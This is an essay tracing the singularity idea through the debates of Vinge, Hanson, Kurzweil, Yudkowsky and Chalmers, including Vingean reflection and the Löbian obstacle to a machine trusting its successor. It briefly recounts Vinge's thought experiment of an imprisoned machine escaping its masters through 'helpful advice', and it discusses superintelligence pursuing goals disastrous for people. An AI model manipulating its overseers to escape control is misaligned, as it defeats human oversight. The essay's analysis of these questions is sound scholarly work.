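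### Predicting a better chess player

The usual argument against predictability is a proof by contradiction. If a weak chess player could always predict a much stronger player's moves, he could make those moves himself and play just as well. He does not play that well, so he cannot always predict them. Similarly, according to the LessWrong entry on the event horizon thesis, anyone who could always predict what a superintelligence would do would also be a superintelligence.

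The argument is sound, but it only rules out predicting every move exactly. A beginner can often foresee that a grandmaster will recapture a queen. *What is Vinge's principle?* also limits the argument to "rich" domains, which are too complicated for the weaker mind to make perfect decisions. Noughts and crosses is not rich, because a careful child can find a best move in every position, and a superintelligence could not play better than that.

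A comment on Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, raises another objection. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, ran a program whose calculations somebody could, in principle, carry out on paper. That person would predict every move without being good at chess.

But the person and the paper together would play as well as Deep Blue, so the argument still holds if it refers to the whole calculation rather than to the person's understanding. The calculation would also take too long to be useful. If a machine examines 100 million positions a second, a person working through one position a second would need about three years to reproduce one second of its play.

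The outcome of a chess game can be much easier to predict than the moves. Deep Blue's programmers could not have named its moves in advance, but they knew that it would try to win. LessWrong's *Vingean uncertainty* describes how, as a program becomes sufficiently intelligent, observers become less confident about its exact actions and more confident about the final outcome. A strong player's moves are unpredictable but serve a goal, whereas nobody would expect a program that chose legal moves at random to win, even though its moves would also be hard to predict.

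An observer has to know the goal to make this kind of prediction. Deep Blue's programmers knew its goal because they had built it in. If people did not know a superintelligence's goal, they could infer from its ability only that it would probably achieve that goal.

The observer also has to know roughly what the agent can do. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, gives the example of a novice playing against a powerful chess program. The novice cannot imagine everything the program might do on the board, but can be sure it will not knock the board over. A superintelligence acting in the wider world would have many more kinds of move. The imprisoned machine in Vinge's thought experiment escapes by giving its masters "helpful advice", which they had regarded as its product rather than as a move against them.

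### The exchange of 1998

The economist Robin Hanson arranged the first organised debate on these questions. Hanson (1998) explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that conversations about the singularity ranged so widely that they rarely examined any one topic closely. He therefore invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version, and 13 did. I. J. Good was invited but did not contribute. Vinge replied to the comments, and for two weeks in September anyone could join the discussion on the Extropians mailing list.

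Vinge was used to critics who doubted that anyone could build a machine mind equal to a human one. These critics mostly objected to his claim that people could not know what superhuman minds would be like. Vinge had compared the gap between posthumans and people to that between people and goldfish. Hanson answered that goldfish fail to understand people because goldfish seem incapable of abstract thought. People have a general language and general theories of computation, which Hanson thought were enough to grasp the nature of minds much more capable than their own. Groups of people already manage systems too complex for any one member.

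The commentator Damien Sullivan compared the gap between human and superhuman minds to the difference between a computer with 4 kilobytes of memory and one with 16 megabytes. The second has about 4,000 times as much memory but is the same kind of machine. Sullivan saw no reason to believe in minds so far above human ones that they would differ in kind, as a computer does from a wristwatch. He thought an open-minded person could understand anything a superhuman mind did, given enough time and data.

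Hanson and Sullivan had a good answer to the claim that people could never understand posthumans, but a weaker one to the claim that people could not predict them, because an explanation that takes a century to follow does not help anyone prepare for next week. Sullivan conceded something close to this, allowing that beings who thought a thousand times faster might arise and "swamp us all".

Hal Finney, a programmer on the list, examined a similar comparison, that people would understand posthumans no better than insects understand people. Insects probably do not understand anything in the human sense, but they have a model of the world built into their behaviour, and Finney thought that model worked reasonably well on people. Butterflies avoid large animals, including humans, some of whom try to catch them. Lice, fleas and cockroaches have thrived in human company. Finney concluded that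 people might similarly predict some simple things about posthumans while missing most of their mental life.

Insects, however, acquired these habits over a very long period of natural selection among large animals, and people have no such experience with posthumans. The habits also fail when people do something new. An insect's habit of avoiding swats does not protect it when people spray a field with insecticide.

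### Limits from physics, economics and values

Other participants looked for constraints that would apply to any mind. The physicist Michael Nielsen pointed out that a prediction does not have to be certain to be useful. Before the 1996 American presidential election, nobody could be sure that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the information people had made it very likely. Nielsen thought that people could similarly judge some posthuman futures more likely than others, and rule some out.

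Nielsen's examples of limits on a superintelligence came from physics and computer science. Faster-than-light signals would make it possible to send messages into the past, so they are very probably impossible even for a superintelligence. In 1982 physicists proved that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. They used only principles known since the 1920s, which suggests that existing theories may imply other limits that nobody has found yet. Vinge had once suggested that after the singularity people might be able to attain any goal they could state and measure success at. He agreed that Nielsen had found clear goals that would remain unattainable.

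AI Impacts, a research group, gives a later example from chaos theory. Each time a pinball hits one of the round disks on the table, the uncertainty about its position grows by a factor of about five. After twelve bounces, the uncertainty has grown about 240 million-fold, from the size of an atom to the size of a disk. No mind could measure the starting position precisely enough to predict the ball's path beyond that point. A superintelligence could still control where the ball goes by rearranging the table. Such limits rule out certain feats, but they are little help in predicting which of the possible ones a superintelligence would choose.

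Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who later wrote a well-known book on superintelligence, argued that if several independent agents compete after the singularity, economic rationality should make some of their behaviour predictable. But he suspected that there might be only one such agent, with no competition to constrain it. Max More expected that even a superintelligence would need money, physical experiments and the cooperation of slower people and organisations. Vinge doubted that this dependence would last. In reply to a similar point by the novelist and physicist Gregory Benford, he said that superhuman beings would probably soon have their own infrastructure.

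Bostrom's most ambitious suggestion was that predicting the long-run future might only require knowing what the people who created the first superintelligence valued. They could influence its values, and it would then have great power to arrange the world accordingly. He listed some difficulties. The creators might make a serious mistake and give the machine values they had not intended. Even if its values were known, it might be very hard to work out which arrangement of matter would satisfy them best. And people who knew that arrangement in the abstract might still have no idea what living in it would feel like.

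He also pointed out that if the strong form of unpredictability is true, people could not anticipate how their actions would affect the world after the singularity, and so would have no reason to try to make it turn out well. This is a problem for Vinge, who had recommended intelligence amplification partly as a way to choose better initial conditions. That advice assumes that people can foresee at least some effects of their choice.

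### What Vinge kept and what he gave up

In his replies, Vinge reduced his position to two points. If technical progress continued for another few years, it could plausibly produce superhuman intelligence. That intelligence would then lead to forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He thought this mild version of his claim was still very credible. His intuition still favoured the strong version, in which superhumans are unknowable, but he admitted that he had no decisive argument for it.

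He had moved towards Hanson's view over the previous five or ten years. He suggested that the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no greater than a human intellect. Most of what happens in a human mind is unconscious, and a superhuman might be much like a person with extraordinarily good intuition. It would correlate vast amounts of information unconsciously, and a fairly ordinary conscious part would decide what to do. People could imagine such a being without much trouble, even if they could not reproduce its hunches.

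Vinge's remaining reasons concerned identity. He agreed with Lorrey that people who became superhuman would see the singularity more as a horizon. But "horizon" suggested to him that the same people would still be there afterwards, and he was not sure they would be. When a four-cell embryo becomes a child, one could call the child merely an enhanced embryo, but the change is so large that the description seems wrong. Vinge also thought about the distributed computer systems of the time, in which processes could split, merge and disappear. If some of those processes had human abilities, it might no longer be clear who "we" were.

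Vinge gave an example in an essay attached to his replies. Bacteria exchange genes across very different types, so the losers in their competition often contribute to later solutions. Companies that fail can also pass on their knowledge, usually without anyone dying. Vinge imagined a network of billions of reasoning nodes that form a large mind to work on a difficult problem, then split into smaller ones, some perhaps of human size. He offered this as one "possible flavor of unknowability", and marked the phrase as a joke because anything he could describe was not entirely unknowable.

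Hanson complained that the word "unknowable" had discouraged many intelligent people from thinking past a certain point, and asked Vinge to rebuke fans who told others not to try. Vinge replied that he enjoyed such speculation, and that if the takeoff was soft it was "a matter of life and death". On 15 September he ranked the possibilities, though he called it foolish to bet. He put a very hard takeoff through finely distributed computing first. His second was that there would be no singularity, because people would fail to manage the complexity of software. Intelligence amplification tied for third with the gradual merging of humanity and its machines into one superorganism.

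Hanson accepted that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable" and said the central disagreement was now about timing. He wrote that most thoughtful people would agree that the world may be very hard to imagine after a billion more years of technology, whereas Vinge claimed that a comparable change would probably take only a few years once superhuman AI appeared. Hanson understood him to mean that progress speeds up with the speed of the processors involved. He objected that progress had accelerated over the last hundred thousand years while brains ran at the same speed, and that computers had become far faster during the twentieth century without much increase in the rate of progress. Finney answered that computers might still have been too small a part of the world's total thinking power to make a difference.

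The speed of the transition affects the argument about prediction, because people can revise their models during a slow transition but not during one that takes hours. Hanson wanted Vinge to defend the faster timetable, but Vinge treated speed as a separate question from the definition of the singularity. On 16 September Hanson gave up, concluding that Vinge seemed to mean by "singularity" only that big changes would come when superhumans arrived.

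### Trusting a successor

The same difficulty can arise for a machine. In recursive self-improvement, each system designs a more capable successor, so it cannot predict exactly what the successor will do. It has to approve the design without knowing what the successor will observe, think or do at each moment, and can reason about these things only in general statements, such as "whatever this machine observes, it will act safely". The Arbital entry calls this kind of reasoning Vingean reflection.

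Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares of MIRI discussed the problem in *Vingean Reflection* (2015), concentrating on machines that act only on the basis of formal proofs. They thought real machines were unlikely to rely entirely on proofs, but considered proof the best available model of abstract reasoning about a successor.

Suppose that machine A does its reasoning in a formal theory T, a set of axioms and rules that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic and also describes the machine's surroundings. A performs an action only if T proves that the action is safe. It is considering whether to build machine B, which works much faster but follows the same rule and uses the same theory. One would expect A to approve, but the reasoning runs into an obstacle:

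1. A has to prove that whatever B does will be safe.
2. A knows that B acts only when T proves that the action is safe.
3. To finish the argument, A must get from "T proves that this action is safe" to "this action is safe".
4. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, applies to any statement S. If T proves "if T proves S, then S is true", then T already proves S.
5. A can therefore take step 3 for a given action only if T already proves that action safe. To take it for every action open to B, T would have to prove all of them safe, including the dangerous ones.

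Löb's theorem follows from Kurt Gödel's better-known result that no consistent theory of this strength can prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves "if T proves S, then S is true". Now add "S is false" to T as an extra axiom. The enlarged theory proves that T does not prove S. But T fails to prove S exactly when the enlarged theory is consistent, so the enlarged theory has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's result, it must be inconsistent, which means that T proves S.

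A would have the same trouble predicting an exact copy of itself, or its own future decisions, so the obstacle does not come from B's greater speed.

One way around this is to give A a stronger theory, consisting of T and the assumption that everything T proves is true. A can then complete step 3 and approve a successor that uses T alone. But that successor can approve only a machine with a still weaker theory. If the first machine's theory adds ten such assumptions to T, each covering the theory before it, the method works for ten generations of successors and then stops. The later machines may have better hardware and find proofs faster, but they cannot prove some statements that their ancestors could, even though the process is supposed to produce ever more capable reasoners.

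More permissive rules can cause a different failure. Suppose a machine must make sure that a button is eventually pressed, and may leave the job to any successor that it trusts to get it done. It can hand the job over today, and its successor can do the same tomorrow for the same reason. If every machine in the line does this, the button is never pressed.

The layered theories solve the problem for a fixed number of generations, but they do not give a machine a general way to trust successors that reason as strongly as it does. They also assume that "safe" is defined correctly inside T. If the definition is wrong, A can prove that its successor will satisfy the definition and still approve a dangerous machine.

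## How Kurzweil, Yudkowsky and Hanson changed the meaning, 1996 to 2008

A machine needs to trust its successor only if machines design their successors. Vinge expected them to, but around the time of the 1998 debate other writers were using "singularity" for futures that do not depend on machines designing machines. The inventor Ray Kurzweil meant the steep part of a long technological trend, and Robin Hanson meant a jump in economic growth. Eliezer Yudkowsky kept Vinge's idea of machines designing machines and used "singularity" to mean only that.

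### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001) argued in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that people underestimate future change because a short stretch of an exponential curve looks straight. His law is that each stage of an evolutionary process, whether biological or technological, supplies the tools for the next, so the process speeds up. Any single method, such as shrinking transistors, follows an S-curve, growing slowly at first, then quickly, then levelling off. Another method then takes over, and the chain of S-curves keeps overall growth exponential.

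Kurzweil's best evidence is a chart of 49 calculators and computers, starting with the machines that processed the 1890 American census. For each, he plotted how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy, adjusted for inflation. He used a scale on which steady exponential growth makes a straight line, but his points curved upwards. The doubling time shrank from three years between 1910 and 1950 to two years until 1966 and about one year by 2001. Integrated circuits were only the fifth technology on the chart, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors.

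To explain the curve, Kurzweil supposed that computing power per dollar, V, is proportional to people's knowledge of how to build computers. That knowledge grows at a rate proportional to V multiplied by total spending on computers. If spending is constant, V grows exponentially. If spending also grows exponentially, the growth rate of V itself rises exponentially, and V follows a "double exponential". (The solution he printed has the square of time in the exponent, which is slower growth, but his equations do lead to a double exponential.) His fit to the twentieth-century data was

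V = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11).

Under this formula, V's doubling time is about four years in 1900, fifteen months in 2000 and eight months in 2045. Unlike speed in Yudkowsky's halving series, V never becomes infinite, because spending follows a fixed schedule however good the computers get. Kurzweil acknowledged that the curve has no mathematical break and that growth would look infinite only to people whose minds had stayed the same.

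Kurzweil therefore had to set the date by something other than the shape of the curve. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he put the brain's capacity at about 10^16 calculations per second, or 10^26 for ten billion people. He expected $1,000 to buy 10^26 calculations per second by the mid-2040s. A trillion dollars a year would then buy a billion times the capacity of the whole human race, and he thought this change profound enough to set the date at 2045. But he could have chosen a different multiple. He expected machines to overtake the combined capacity of all living people in the early 2030s, which would have been an equally reasonable date.

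Kurzweil described the singularity as a period rather than a single event, because he expected people to change along with the machines. He thought hardware alone would not produce intelligence, so researchers would scan the brain, eventually with robots the size of blood cells, and copy its methods. People would also add artificial parts to their own brains, until most of their thinking was non-biological. The resulting intelligence would "continue to represent the human civilization". His sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), kept the prediction of a merger and the dates of 2029 for machines of human ability and 2045 for the singularity. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him as saying that by 2045 people will "multiply our effective intelligence a billion fold".

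Kurzweil kept Vinge's idea of intelligence far above the present human level, reached partly by amplifying people, but dropped the claim that nobody could see past the singularity. In Kurzweil (2006), *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, he called seeing past it difficult but not impossible. He also replaced Vinge's trigger, the first superhuman mind, with a trend that had been running for more than a century. A long slowdown in the growth of computing power per dollar, with no new technology to restore the pace, would refute his law of accelerating returns. His forecast could also fail while the law held, if machines had the brain's computing power for many years without matching its abilities.

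### Milestones and the complexity brake

The computer chart measures a definite quantity, but Kurzweil also claimed that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade, so that the twenty-first century would see about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. Ten decades at 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 1,024 times the starting rate add up to 20,460 years. This sum counts each decade at the rate reached only at its end, and smooth doubling gives about 14,800. Either total requires a unit of progress, and Kurzweil used the time between major changes. The first cells took billions of years, the body plans of the Cambrian explosion tens of millions and *Homo sapiens* hundreds of thousands. By the year 1000 a major change took a century or two, and by 2001 only a few years.

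Critics object that the choice of milestones produces the curve. Suppose somebody lists one notable event from a billion years ago, one from a hundred million, one from ten million, and so on down to ten years ago. Each gap is a tenth of the one before, so the list shows a perfect acceleration whatever happened. People tend to make lists like this because they know recent history in more detail. Someone who did the same in 1900 would have found progress accelerating towards 1900.

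In his 2005 book, Kurzweil answered with fifteen lists of milestones drawn from other people's work, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and Carl Sagan's calendar of the universe, which gave similar curves. This is a good answer to the suspicion that he picked events to suit his theory, but it answers the objection itself less well, because everyone who compiled a list also knew more about recent times.

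Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves raised a different objection in 2011. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they argued that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that there are three ways to get that software: understand the brain in detail, duplicate it, or build something equivalent from scratch. They thought the first was unlikely by 2045 because of what they called the complexity brake. They wrote, in a passage quoted in Kling's *The Complexity Brake*, that the deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. Evolution has shaped each structure in the brain for its own task, unlike the billions of identical transistors in a computer.

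In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen had borrowed his book's title, apparently without reading the book, and had cited only the 2001 essay. His main argument was that the brain's design has to fit into the genome, which he estimated at about 50 million bytes after compression, so the brain must repeat a limited number of patterns many times. This is a fair reply to the claim that every structure is unique, but a short description can still be very hard to understand. Biologists can read the whole genome without being able to work out from it how a brain develops, let alone how it thinks.

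Both sides overestimated the role of neuroscience. Engineers built the language models of the 2020s by training large networks on text, without a detailed theory of the brain. The complexity brake may well slow brain science, but it did not stop these engineers, because they took the third of Allen and Greaves's routes.

### Yudkowsky's chain reaction

Yudkowsky's version of the singularity was I. J. Good's intelligence explosion, but it could start with any technology that raises intelligence, including links between brains and computers. In his 2007 post, he compared the feedback to nuclear fission. Each uranium atom that splits releases neutrons that may split others, and whether the reaction grows depends on the average number of further splits each one causes.

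He applied the same test to improvements in intelligence. Suppose that each improvement leads, on average, to 0.9 others of similar size. One improvement is then followed by 0.9, then 0.81, and the total never exceeds ten. If each one leads to 1.1 others, the fiftieth generation alone contains about 117 improvements. He thought the average would be above 1 and that progress would then run at the speed of transistors instead of neurons, though not necessarily along a smooth curve, until it hit physical limits.

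Whether the average is above 1 depends on how quickly minds become harder to design. The essayist Gwern quotes a calculation by the computer scientist and novelist Ramez Naam. Naam wrote that if the difficulty rises with the square of the intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design only a machine 70 per cent as intelligent as itself. That figure does not fit his starting point, in which a team with intelligence 1 has already built a mind of 2. If a mind of 2 can handle twice the difficulty in the same time, it can build one of about 2.8. The next machines reach 3.4 and 3.7, and the series levels off at 4, so Naam was still right that there would be no explosion under this assumption.

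In his post, Yudkowsky mainly complained about people who mixed up three different schools of thought about the singularity. He gave each school a modest core claim and a strong one.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much will change | Progress follows smooth curves that can date new inventions, including AI |
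| Event horizon | Minds smarter than humans will make the future stranger than most science fiction | Nobody less intelligent can predict anything about that future |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can make still smarter ones | The feedback runs away and soon produces superintelligence |

The schools' core claims support one another, but their strong claims conflict. Someone who forecasts 2099 by extending today's Moore's law past the arrival of superhuman AI is predicting a future that the event horizon school calls unpredictable. They are also assuming that progress will keep its old pace after much faster minds take over the research, which the intelligence explosion school denies. Yudkowsky called the mixture of these claims "Singularity paste".

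The mixing hurt his own school. *Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’* describes how the reviewer first came across the singularity in a Wikipedia article full of Kurzweil's quotations and exponential graphs. The reviewer objected to the graphs and dismissed the whole group of ideas, despite already believing that AI was achievable and would have profound effects.

Yudkowsky kept Vinge's idea that a mind more capable than any human would cause runaway progress. He dropped the claim that the results were absolutely unpredictable, and the argument in his post includes no date. Evidence of steeply diminishing returns would count heavily against his view, for example if AI systems did most of the work of AI research for years without speeding up progress. No AI system could do that work in 2007, so this could not be tested then.

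### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson's singularity does not need a mind smarter than a person. In his paper *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (begun in 1998, revised in 2000), he fitted curves to 54 estimates of total world output over two million years. A combination of three exponentials fitted well, each representing an economy with its own steady doubling time. Hanson compared them with the earlier growth of animal brains.

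| What grew | Doubling time | Speed relative to the one before |
|---|---|---|
| Largest animal brains | 34 million years | |
| Foraging economy | 224,000 years | 152 times |
| Farming economy | 909 years | 246 times |
| Industrial economy | 6.3 years | 144 times |

World output was actually doubling about every fifteen years. Hanson explains the difference by modelling the industrial revolution as a slow transition that would not be half complete until 2020. The doubling time would keep falling towards 6.3 years.

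To estimate how fast the next economy would grow, Hanson assumed that its growth would outpace industry's by about the same factor as in one of the past jumps. The industrial economy doubles in about 2,300 days. Dividing that by the factors for the past jumps, 152, 246 and 144, gives 15, 9 and 16 days, so world output would double roughly every one to two weeks.

The three results agree closely, but they depend on the choice of model. Hanson also tried adding four exponentials, which fitted almost as well, with an average error of 1.8 per cent instead of 1.7. With that model, the next doubling time could be anywhere between 18 days and four years. In June 1998 he had given a similarly wide range, one month to four years, in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a message to the Extropians.

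Hanson tested both models by fitting them to data up to 1900 and using them to predict growth in the twentieth century. World output grew 37-fold. The four-part sum predicted 35-fold growth, while the model he preferred predicted 22-fold, mostly because it put the transition to industry forty years too late. It still gave nearly the same final doubling time for industry, 6.4 years. He concluded that such models are better at estimating growth rates than dates.

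Hanson had only two population estimates for the time before 10,000 BC: about 10,000 people two million years ago and half a million people 750,000 years ago. A contributor to the forum discussion *Does economic history point toward a singularity* thought the data were so bad that elaborate mathematics might give no more insight than an argument in words. The contributor also pointed out that any curve fits the data if the model is only a curve plus an unspecified error.

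Growth curves that reach infinity on a finite date can be poor forecasts. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published a population curve that reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, but population growth began to slow within about a decade. Hanson found that the curve of this type that best fitted his own data reached infinity in 2004 and had an average error of 10 per cent, which gives some support to his picture of separate jumps with steady growth in between.

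He explained what might cause another jump in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in 2008. Even a radical improvement to one sector, such as energy or transport, would not be enough, because each is a small part of the economy. Human labour is different, since wages take about two thirds of income in rich countries. Hanson guessed that the first machines able to replace it would be emulations, detailed computer models of particular people's brains. Growth would then speed up for three reasons:

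- Companies could copy a trained worker far faster than people can raise and educate one.
- The cost of workers would fall as quickly as the cost of computers.
- A faster-growing economy would put more money into improving computers.

In this article Hanson expected the world economy to double in between a week and a month. Those figures do not follow from the fifteen-year doubling time he used there. Dividing fifteen years by the past jumps of 250 and 60 gives three weeks to three months. A six-year doubling time fits better, and Hanson had said in *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* that industry was slowly approaching that rate.

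Hanson kept Vinge's expectation that thinking machines would bring an abrupt change within about a century. He dropped superhuman intelligence, which Vinge considered the essence of the singularity, and unpredictability entirely. He forecast wages, rents, interest rates and skyscrapers housing billions of robots a few millimetres tall. His theory would fail if machines could do nearly all human work at low cost and output still took about fifteen years to double. The theory is much harder to refute if the machines never arrive. By one of his methods, the next jump in economic growth was already overdue in 2000, and by another it could come as late as 2162.

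### The singularitarians and their institutions

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about these ideas on the Extropians' mailing list. The group had formed around *Extropy*, a magazine that Max More and Tom Bell founded in 1988, and it favoured longer lives, enhanced minds and as few limits on technology as possible. Its list of frequently asked questions once defined the singularity as the moment when technology develops fastest, just before it starts to slow down. Yudkowsky objected that this was only a definition, which gave no reason to expect such a moment and described no consequences if it came.

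In 1991 an Extropian who wrote as Mark Plus used "Singularitarian" for anybody who believed in the concept of a singularity. By 2000 Yudkowsky was using it for an activist who wanted the singularity to happen and worked to bring it about. Kurzweil broadened the term again in his 2005 book to mean a person who understands the singularity and has thought about what it means for their own life.

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, who provided the money. Its first purpose was to hasten the singularity by building an AI that could improve itself. Yudkowsky had assumed that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out what was right. He came to think that even an extremely intelligent machine could pursue goals that were disastrous for people, in which case building it sooner would only bring the disaster sooner. In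 2001 he published a long proposal for "Friendly AI", and by 2005, when the institute moved to Silicon Valley, its main subject was how to make such a machine safe. It later changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

The institute also brought the idea to a wider public. It held the first Singularity Summit at Stanford University in May 2006, with Kurzweil as the main speaker and the environmental writer Bill McKibben among the critics. The summit became annual. The New Atlantis (2009) reported from the New York summit that Kurzweil answered common misconceptions instead of his best critics, and that the audience loved it.

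In 2008 Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis founded Singularity University, which opened the next year at a NASA research centre in California. It did not award degrees. It offered short courses on fast-moving technologies, mainly to entrepreneurs and executives, and taught them how to profit from exponential trends. By then the Singularity Institute, a separate organisation co-founded by Yudkowsky, was warning that superhuman AI might kill everybody.

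### "The Rapture of the Nerds"

In *The Singularity*, a talk to the Long Now Foundation, the novelist Bruce Sterling (2004) applied the phrase "rapture for nerds" to believers who simply waited for the event. Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* (1998) had already made the joke, which refers to some Christians' belief that God will carry the faithful up to heaven before the troubles at the end of the world. Sterling said people waiting for the singularity saw no need to persuade voters or raise money because they had a smooth line on a graph. He called the singularity "an end-of-history notion" that was showing its age, since it was nearly 2005 and the world was still intelligible.

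Sterling also argued that the singularity's supporters never defined intelligence, and that leaving a term undefined lets anyone "divide by zero" and get infinite speed. But he did not think the whole subject was a fantasy. He said he worried about human thought becoming an industrial product, and he considered ways to slow the technology down, such as a Nobel Prize for scientists who gave up dangerous research.

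Other critics made the comparison with religion more bluntly. *I Robot*, a magazine profile of Kurzweil, quotes the biologist P. Z. Myers as calling his theories "New Age spiritualism". In June 2008 IEEE Spectrum published a special issue on the singularity, with an introduction titled "Waiting for the Rapture". According to *Coming soon (or not)*, a blog post by one of the contributors, the editors had invited articles on "the singularity idea in all its loopy glory". Vinge and Hanson both wrote for the issue, however, so it was not a one-sided attack.

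The philosopher Alfred Nordmann made the most detailed criticism in *Singular Simplicity* (2008). He called the singularity a myth, but he accused its proponents more of bad reasoning than of religious belief. He first denied that technology was accelerating. His grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, saw the arrival of electric light, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and nuclear power, and child mortality in industrial countries fell by 80 per cent in those years. Nordmann, born in 1956, thought the new technologies of his own lifetime had mattered much less.

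Even if progress had accelerated, Nordmann thought it foolish to assume that the trend would continue. In 2002 people could send 2 bits a minute to a computer through a brain interface, and by 2006 they could send 40. Enthusiasts concluded that such links would be as fast as speech by 2020. If speeds had kept growing twentyfold every four years, they would have passed a million bits a minute by then. Nordmann objected that the curve leaves out the real limit, which is how hard the user has to concentrate to send each bit. Removing that limit would require much better knowledge of how particular thoughts correspond to events in the brain.

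He also suggested why such forecasts went unchallenged. Large projects combine fields so different that a physiologist and an electronics engineer have to trust each other. Researchers who would attack an extravagant claim in their own subject accept one from a colleague in another, especially when they are applying for money together.

The brain interface is a good example of careless extrapolation, but Nordmann's story of his grandmother has the same weakness as Kurzweil's milestones, because the result depends on which inventions one counts. In a comment under the article, one reader posted a long list of changes since 1957, including personal computers, satellites and medical scanners, and added that a history of acceleration is only supporting evidence. The real question was whether people could build an AI that improves itself, and Nordmann had barely addressed it. In Yudkowsky's terms,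 Nordmann attacked accelerating change but did not refute the intelligence explosion.

Yudkowsky called the religious comparison a "dreaded fourth meaning" of the singularity, which he said people invented after reading about the subject at third hand and missing all three arguments. A forecast may resemble a religious story and still be right, so critics have to show which premise is false. The comparison also fits some singularity thinkers better than others. Believers in the Rapture expect God to save them, whereas Vinge listed human extinction among the possible results, and the Singularity Institute had concluded that the outcome would probably be terrible without a great deal of work.

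Kurzweil gave the critics more material. In *The Singularity Is Near* he wrote that evolution moves towards greater knowledge, beauty and love, qualities that people ascribe without limit to God, and that freeing thought from its biological form is essentially a spiritual undertaking. He divided history into six epochs, in the last of which the universe "wakes up". These claims do not affect his data on the price of computing, but they are not supported by that data.

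## From a movement to an academic argument, 2008 to 2024

While magazines were comparing the singularity with a religion, the main professional society of AI researchers, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), asked a panel of its own experts about it. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then AAAI's president, convened the panel in 2008 to consider the field's long-term future, and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. According to AAAI, the panel met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar on the Californian coast.

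Molecular biologists met at Asilomar in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, acknowledged the symbolism of meeting there. But they pointed out that the biologists had met during a moratorium on their own research, because the techniques were advancing so fast, whereas AI researchers openly called the pace of their field somewhat disappointing.

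The panel was sceptical about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and any large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. It suggested telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely. But some members wanted more research to define "intelligence explosion" and distinguish its possible forms, which they thought would help people judge how likely it was. These recommendations fit together badly, since it is hard to be confident that an event is improbable before defining it precisely. The interim report gives no probabilities and no argument for the scepticism, so it is mainly evidence of what leading researchers believed in 2009.

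According to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*, AAAI reported in March 2025 that 76 per cent of 475 AI researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce general intelligence. This doubt is about one method of reaching human-level AI, whereas the panel had considered what might happen after that.

### Chalmers's argument in three premises

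David Chalmers, a philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, offered definitions of the kind the panel had wanted. The Singularity Institute's summit of 2009 had invited him to speak, and he credited the invitation with spurring him to think further about the subject. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human. "AI++" was a machine as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Each step of his argument holds only in the absence of what he called "defeaters", such as a disaster:

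1. People will build AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. AI++ will therefore arrive before too long.

To be cautious, Chalmers defined "before long" as within centuries and "soon after" as within decades. He said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, but he gave it a better than even chance before 2100.

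Chalmers gave two arguments for the first premise. First, the brain appears to be a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. The arguments could fail if the brain depends on something that no machine can reproduce, or if evolution was extraordinarily lucky. Chalmers avoided disputes about machine consciousness by measuring intelligence purely by behaviour.

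The second premise depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers pointed out that some methods of making intelligent beings do not improve with practice. People who get better at biological reproduction, for example, do not have more intelligent children. Brain emulation has a similar limit, because a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. But with machine learning, people can usually improve the algorithm or train it for longer.

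Chalmers supported the third premise with Good's argument and identified an assumption that Good had left unstated. This assumption, which Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, is that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose each machine can design a successor 10 per cent more intelligent than itself. After 49 generations, the latest machine is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the first designer. If the gain instead halves with each generation, from 10 per cent to 5 and then 2.5, no machine is ever more than about 21 per cent more intelligent than the first designer, even if the series is infinite.

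The thesis also depends on how one measures intelligence. Chalmers conceded that if the argument works on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic one. He therefore restated it without relying on the concept of intelligence. The restated argument requires only an ability, such as programming, that helps its owner create systems with more of the same ability, and a link between that ability and others that people care about. Runaway growth in programming ability might increase scientific ability without increasing wisdom.

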